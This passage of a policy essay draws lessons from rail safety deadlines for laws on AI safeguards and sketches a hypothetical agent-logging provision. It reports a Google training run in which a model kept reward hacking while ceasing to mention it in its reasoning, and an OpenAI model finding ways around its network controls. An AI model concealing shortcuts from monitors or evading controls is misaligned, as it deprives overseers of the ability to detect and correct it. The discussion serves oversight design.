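FRA had too few PTC specialists, and before 2015 it could not track individual railroads' progress. AI regulators are starting from a similar position. The AI Act was delayed partly because European governments were slow to set up the authorities that will enforce it. In the United States, two House members who asked OpenAI about the July break-in received a letter but not the logs.

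The Commission's power to recall a model does not solve this problem, because officials first have to know that something is wrong. FRA also had the legal authority to impose ruinous fines, but it used its powers more effectively after 2015, when it had yearly targets and quarterly reports to check.

Slow reviews are a bigger problem for AI than for rail. By early 2019, FRA was taking 331 days on average to review a PTC safety plan, but the system under review changed little in that time. An AI developer might release several new models during a review that long.

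### How far models could move before a deadline

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete tasks of that length half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

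If the trend continued for *m* months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6). The table starts from 27 hours.

| Period | Doublings | Growth | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 331 days, FRA's average review | 3 | 8 times | 5 to 6 weeks of full-time work |
| 18 months, the delay in the SAFE AI draft | 5 | 32 times | About 5 months of full-time work |
| 7 years, roughly what railroads had at first | 23 | About 10 million times | About 140,000 years of full-time work |

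The last row is implausible as a forecast and is useful mainly for showing that nobody writing a law today can describe the models it would apply to in seven years. The 18-month row is more plausible and matters more for the bills now in Congress.

There are good reasons to expect the trend to slow. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers train models heavily in these fields because computers can check the answers, and work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's own tests support this, since models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress also depends on spending and chip supplies, which cannot double indefinitely.

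AI progress could also speed up. In its study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Summarizing the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

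The problem for a legislature does not depend on the exact growth rate. If the time horizon took twice as long to double as METR estimates, it would still grow nearly sixfold in 18 months and more than 3,000-fold in seven years.

Some safeguards still work as models' time horizons grow. Control Room blocks output whether the job would take a person an hour or a month, provided that the model cannot get around it. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of its research network. Safeguards that rely on the model revealing what it is doing are more fragile.

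### When a monitoring method stops working

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can spoil this method. In a small training run not meant for any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

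The model learned to write less about shortcuts but kept taking them. Signs of reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly) rose by 26% during the run, while the use of words related to hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose that a model hacks 100 tasks at the start, and a monitor that reads its reasoning detects 89 of them. By the end, the model hacks 126 tasks and the monitor detects 80. The monitor would show a 10% improvement, even though total hacks rose by 26% and undetected hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

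This was one small run, so the figures may not hold for a full-sized model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the finding as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

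Models may also differ in ways that nobody has tested for when a law passes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a researcher's online notes, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Outsiders did not know this when the model came out, because the test for it did not exist yet.

A law that specified this kind of monitor could therefore require something that had lost much of its value by the deadline. Enforcement could reduce that value further. For example, fining developers for each suspicious passage would give them a reason to train models to stop writing such passages, which is roughly what Google did by accident.

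### The case against the comparison

PTC had a fixed goal. Congress named four kinds of accident for PTC to prevent, and a train needed the same distance to brake in 2020 as in 2008. FRA could therefore estimate how well the public was protected by counting the miles of track where the system was running. Nobody can list the ways an AI system might fail with the same confidence, and a developer could install monitoring on every job without catching the failures that matter. Unlike a train, an AI model can also look for ways around its safeguards, as OpenAI's model did with its network controls in July.

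Coglianese and Crum draw on the same difference when they argue that AI is too varied for fixed rules. Google's result supports their argument against a law that would prescribe a particular way of reading a model's behavior. It is weaker support for an argument against requiring event logs or a stop system, which engineers already know how to build and regulators can test directly.

Delay might also do far more harm with AI than it did with rail. According to federal officials, at least nine people died in accidents after 2015 that PTC would have prevented, and the railroads could reasonably argue that they needed time to test. Mowshowitz thinks that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human help, probably with disastrous results. If he is right, a deadline several years away would come too late, and an imperfect safeguard now would be more useful than a reliable one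 later. If progress slows, the railroads' argument for careful testing would apply more strongly to AI.

These objections are serious enough to rule out using the railroads' twelve years to estimate how long an AI safeguard would take. They apply less to the incentives behind the delay, which did not depend on brakes or radios. Railroads waited because waiting saved money, FRA could not accept honest schedules that ran past the deadline, and Congress would not enforce a date that almost everyone was going to miss.

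## How should a law set a deadline for an AI safety technology?

A deadline is most likely to work if the law fixes a final date, sets earlier milestones, and gives extra time only to companies that have already done most of the work. The law also has to define the technology by a test an outsider can run. This design suits safeguards that engineers already know roughly how to build. For less mature technology, people in AI policy disagree about whether a government should set a date.

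### Should the law wait for the technology?

Much of this disagreement has been over the Chip Security Act, the bill on checking where exported AI chips are. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, makes the clearest case for a firm, early date in *The Chip Security Act*, its defense of the bill. Trade associations want the tracking technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The group calls this a Catch-22, because the same companies oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it as evidence that the technology won't work. Meanwhile, by the estimate it gives, smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024.

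The group's view has some support. Two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks the location of its own AI chips, although a company can do this more easily in its own data centers than in a customer's.

The group says the technology exists. Few people in AI policy openly make the bolder argument that a deadline can bring a technology into existence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, came close in *AI Regulation*, a statement to a 2023 Senate hearing. He told senators it was "no excuse" for developers to say that preventing dangerous behavior was too hard.

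Russell is better known for wanting a duty of result, under which a system that broke the rules would have to leave the market, however hard its developer had tried. Gu (2025), in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, reported Russell's reasoning that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to define "safe". Governments can still list things that systems must never do, and his Senate examples included breaking into other computers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) proposes a softer version of this duty for Britain, with principles that developers must meet "without being too prescriptive about how they should be met." Gabriel Weil would rely on lawsuits, and calls liability the "indispensable core" of AI governance in the title of a 2025 paper that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites.

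A duty of result does not go out of date when models change, but regulators may learn of a failure only after the harm, or never. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face would have crossed Russell's line, but the company had missed months of warning signs because it was not monitoring the right jobs. Russell seems to accept that requiring results alone is not enough, since the Senate list also included a kill switch, which is a technology.

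The chip industry argues for waiting. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, warned that "rushing to legislate" unproven features could damage trust in American chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia worries overseas customers who distrust its chips might buy elsewhere. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law has a separate objection, that a location check could give hackers a new way into the chip. Further testing might reduce that risk, but even a location check that works could still be vulnerable.

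Others have less self-interested reasons to wait. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) would allow rules tied to a technology only where general rules are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits exceed the harm. Brookings describes California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence first and regulate later. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by government-approved private bodies in return for some protection from lawsuits.

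Much of the chip dispute is about what "proven" means. The CAIS Action Fund says tracking can place a chip within about 50 miles. A single server could confirm that only if the chip's reply came back within 0.8 milliseconds, so the server would have to be close by. The method could therefore work well for telling Texas from China but fail to place a chip within 50 miles in many locations. Congress could pay for a public trial with a stated accuracy target and a set number of chips, and have the requirement take effect if the chips passed. The law would have to bar companies that refused to take part from arguing that the technology was untested.

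### A fixed date or a readiness trigger?

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that the EU's rules for high-risk AI apply once supporting standards were ready, with final dates in case the standards stayed late, but lawmakers kept only the dates. A Parliament spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons's news service that they hoped fixed dates would be clearer and more predictable.

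Because the final dates were the same in both versions, the trigger could only have made the rules start earlier. If the Commission had confirmed readiness in March 2027, the rules for listed uses would have started six months later, in September, instead of in December. Any confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference. Lawmakers therefore gave up a possible, slightly earlier start in exchange for certainty about the date.

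They got less certainty than they might have, because the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) asks the Commission only to have the supporting measures in place "in due time."

A trigger with no final date is the easiest design to game. If the clock starts when an industry committee finishes a standard, the companies on the committee can delay it. They can ask for another draft, object to small details or send too few engineers, and nobody can easily prove bad faith. The Commission's proposal limited this risk by letting the Commission treat its own guidelines as sufficient to start the clock. A law can also make the regulator's draft binding if the committee misses a set date.

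If a law exempts products already on the market, as the EU's high-risk rules do, companies can avoid its requirements by launching before the deadline. Giving existing systems a later deadline, as the EU did when it allowed them four extra months to start marking AI content, is safer than an open-ended exemption.

For technology still in research, a law may not be able to guarantee both a date and a level of safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a government that wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and finish AI development by a certain date. In the model, no rule can guarantee both if safety research might be only half as productive as the main estimate. The model covers AI development as a whole, but the same problem applies to detecting misbehavior. A law could set a deadline for developers to run a monitor and publish how much misbehavior it catches,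 but it could not sensibly set one for catching 99%.

### A named technology or a tested function?

Naming a technology in a law tells companies exactly what to buy and makes inspection simple, but it can lock in a poor product. Most supporters of the Chip Security Act prefer that a law require a function instead. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the bill does not prescribe any method of checking a chip's location. EU rules for the most capable AI models also give companies some choice of method. A company that declines to sign the official code of practice, as Meta did, must show that it complies by other adequate means, according to METR (2026).

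The danger is that everyone chooses the cheapest method. According to Newsroom America, the chip bill as drafted would even accept a company's own attestation, which is much weaker evidence than an inspection. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, found another weakness in the March text, which allows "periodic" audits. Smugglers who can predict an audit can move the chips back for the day, which unannounced visits would prevent.

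The original text of the *Chip Security Act 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) already limited the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. Companies benefit from being pessimistic in public under that limit, and Representative Foster said Nvidia was more confident in private than its trade association was. The regulator should run its own trial or question the engineers under oath instead of relying on the association's letter.

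Companies subject to a test are tempted to do only enough to pass it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run cleanly only then. An AI developer could switch on full monitoring only for the jobs it expected an auditor to check. Testers therefore need to choose the time and the job themselves.

A small monthly limit on risk can also permit a large total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that a monthly limit *c* over *T* months allows a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−*cT*), which is 77.2% in its main scenario. A drafter who sets a small failure rate should work out how many failures it permits in a year.

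### Milestones and extra time

Interim milestones reveal problems early, and the 2015 rail law showed that companies will work hard to meet them if an extension depends on it. The argument against them is that they can reward the wrong work, as when railroads installed equipment before the software was finished.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives some theoretical support for starting early. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, rules that moved computing power into safety research early reduced risk most consistently. Requiring a minimum share of computing power for safety research cut the modeled probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, a wide range that mostly reflects how little is known about the productivity of safety research. Delays late in development helped mainly where safety research became more productive with stronger models or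 more computing power, or where danger continued after the period of fastest progress.

A company can game a milestone by choosing what to count. A developer could record a million harmless file searches, leave out the few commands that change security settings, and report 99% coverage. Milestones should cover the riskiest actions first. The law or the regulator should set them, rather than leave them to the companies as the FAST Act did.

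The law also has to say who can grant extensions. If only the legislature can, the regulator cannot accept a company's honest schedule when it runs past the deadline, and late companies have a strong reason to lobby together. An agency with full discretion can respond faster but may keep extending the deadline indefinitely, as happened with container scanning. The law should probably require the agency to grant an extension when a company meets conditions written in the law, and forbid it to grant one otherwise.

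A company that asks for more time should have to show finished work and a specific fault that an independent tester can reproduce. Letters from suppliers are weaker evidence, because a company can cause a supply delay by ordering late. A company can also hide a known fault until the last week and then submit thousands of pages. A duty to report faults promptly makes that harder. EU law adds a useful power, which lets the AI Office make a company's commitments binding during an investigation. A company that asked for six months to finish a repair would then be liable for missing its own schedule.

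### Penalties and temporary safeguards

A fine that rises with time can start low enough that a regulator would impose it and still make a long delay expensive. The main objection is that rising fines don't seem credible when everyone is late, as happened with the railroads in 2015. A company could also return to the lowest rate by complying for a day or moving the work to a subsidiary. To prevent this, the law should count the total days late across the whole corporate group.

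A law should keep fines for missing the deadline separate from fines for incidents that the safeguard reveals. If every logged incident led to a penalty, developers would want to log less. A commentary in Fortune (May 2026) recommends safe harbors, which would protect companies from penalties if they monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly.

Temporary safeguards protect people while a company is late, and they reduce what the company gains by waiting. A cheap temporary measure could become permanent, so it needs an expiry date.

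### Who writes the standard and who checks it?

Companies know their systems best, so they have to help write common standards. But the regulator should control the timetable and publish the drafts, so that smaller companies can object before large ones settle the design. The law must also specify who does what. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logging into AI agents and that the businesses using them protect the logs. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system has to keep the records consistent.

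Putting the whole duty on the businesses that use AI could make matters worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to model the incentives of developers and the specialists who adapt their products. In the model, weak rules for the specialists alone could reduce safety, while suitable standards for both groups could leave both better off. These results are not based on measurements of real companies.

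Regulators need staff before the first milestone. The European Commission estimated that its AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for new supervision and testing duties, 15 of whom it could transfer from other work. Funding the regulator through a levy on developers would make its budget harder for a later legislature to cut, although an agency that depends on industry money may become too close to the industry. Companies can also overwhelm a small agency with paperwork. Automatic approval when the agency misses a review date would encourage this, so temporary safeguards should stay in force until the agency decides.

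The regulator also needs a way to replace a requirement that no longer works. Google's accidental training run, in which a model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts, shows how quickly a monitoring method might lose value. But companies could use an upcoming review as an excuse not to invest, or call a rule obsolete because it is inconvenient. The old requirement should stay in force until a replacement has caught at least as much in a public trial.

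### A worked example: logs of what AI agents do

Suppose a legislature wants frontier developers to keep tamper-evident logs of what AI agents do on their systems. Members of Congress received no logs after OpenAI's July incident, and the EU's logging rule does not cover research agents in general.

The main parts of the technology exist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several methods and reports that a cybersecurity center at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. Finished products are scarcer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists several open-source tools, one of which was still inviting early users that year.

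The provision below is hypothetical, and every number in it is illustrative.

The law would define an agent as any AI model that can change a file, run a program, send a message or spend money without a person approving that step. This wording stops a company from escaping the rule by calling its agents "scripts." The rule also covers existing agents. For each action, the log must show the time, the job, the tool, the instructions sent to the tool and the result. High-risk actions, which are those that reach the internet, change security settings or touch the log, cannot take effect until the log has stored a record of them. The log must capture at least 99.9% of other actions.

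High-risk actions need the stricter rule because agents can take so many actions. If 10,000 agents each act once every two seconds, they take 432 million actions a day, and a log that captures 99.9% of them misses 432,000.

The Singapore Consensus also proposes logging an agent's reasoning. The provision allows this but bars fines based on the logged reasoning, so that developers have no incentive to train models to hide what they are doing.

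**How the log shows tampering.** Software computes a short fingerprint of each record together with the fingerprint before it: *h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁), where *r*ₙ is the record and *H* is a standard cryptographic function. If someone alters record 500, its fingerprint changes and so do all the later ones. An insider could hide the change by recalculating those fingerprints, so once a minute the developer sends the latest one to an outside body. At 32 bytes each, these total about 17 megabytes a year, and they do not expose the records.

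The full log may contain personal data and passwords that would tempt thieves, so the developer has to encrypt sensitive fields, limit who can read them and delete them on a schedule.

**Test.** Fingerprints cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded, so an independent tester has agents carry out 3,000 ordinary actions and 300 high-risk ones at times the developer does not know, including the busiest hours. Every one must appear in the log. A log that misses one ordinary action in 1,000, the most the standard allows, has only a 5% chance of passing. A log that misses one in 10,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time, so the developer may repeat the test once. The repeat raises the chance that a log at the limit passes to about 10%.

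The tester then gets an administrator's password and alters, deletes or reorders 50 records that are more than a minute old. The outside body has to detect every change.

| Time after the law takes effect | What the developer must do (illustrative) | Fine if it does not (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | List every system where agents act, and log high-risk actions on half of them | $150,000 a day |
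| 12 months | Install the log everywhere and pass the tampering test | $150,000 a day |
| 18 months | Pass both tests | $250,000 a day for 30 days, $500,000 a day to day 90, then $1 million a day |

Only one daily fine applies at a time. The regulator has to publish the technical standard by the end of month three, using its own draft if the industry's is unfinished. A levy on developers pays for 20 engineers, who must start before the six-month milestone. After month 30, the regulator reviews the test every year.

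A developer can get an extension of up to six months if it met the 12-month milestone, reported the fault within 30 days of finding it, and let the tester reproduce it. Its repair schedule then becomes binding. Lack of money is not grounds for an extension. From month 18, any late developer must either run only as many agents as its log can handle or have a person approve each high-risk action.

### Three developers under the provision

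Developer A installs the log on time. In month 17 the tester finds that one of the 3,000 ordinary actions is missing from the log. The developer repeats the test two weeks later, passes and pays nothing.

Developer B also meets the 12-month milestone. In month 15 it finds that 10,000 agents produce 5,000 records a second at busy times, but its log can store only 4,000, so the log drops a fifth of the ordinary records. B reports the fault within two weeks, the tester reproduces it, and the regulator extends the deadline to month 22. From month 18, B may run no more than 8,000 agents at once. It passes in month 21 without a fine, but the cap has given it a good reason to hurry. If it had missed the extended deadline, the fines would have started then.

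Developer C does nothing. In month 18 it asks for more time because no supplier sells a complete product. The regulator has to refuse because C missed the 12-month milestone. By then C has paid $55 million for the missed milestones, and another 180 days bring the total to $182 million. If logging costs $50 million a year to run, C has saved at most $75 million over the same period. From the start, each day's fine is larger than that day's saving.

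C might still skip the log and pay the fine if it expected faster research to earn it billions. The temporary safeguard would matter more to such a company than the fine. If C's agents take 10,000 high-risk actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checks take 83 hours of staff time a day, and the agents have to wait. C could tell its staff to approve everything at a glance, so the tester mixes in dangerous requests and treats approving one as a violation. C's public products can keep running during the restriction, which makes it much easier for a regulator to enforce than a shutdown.

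The provision would be under the most pressure if every developer behaved like C, because they could then jointly warn the legislature that the date was impossible, as the railroads did in 2015. But the 12-month milestone would have exposed the problem six months before the deadline, and the tester's reports would show whether any developer had tried to meet it.
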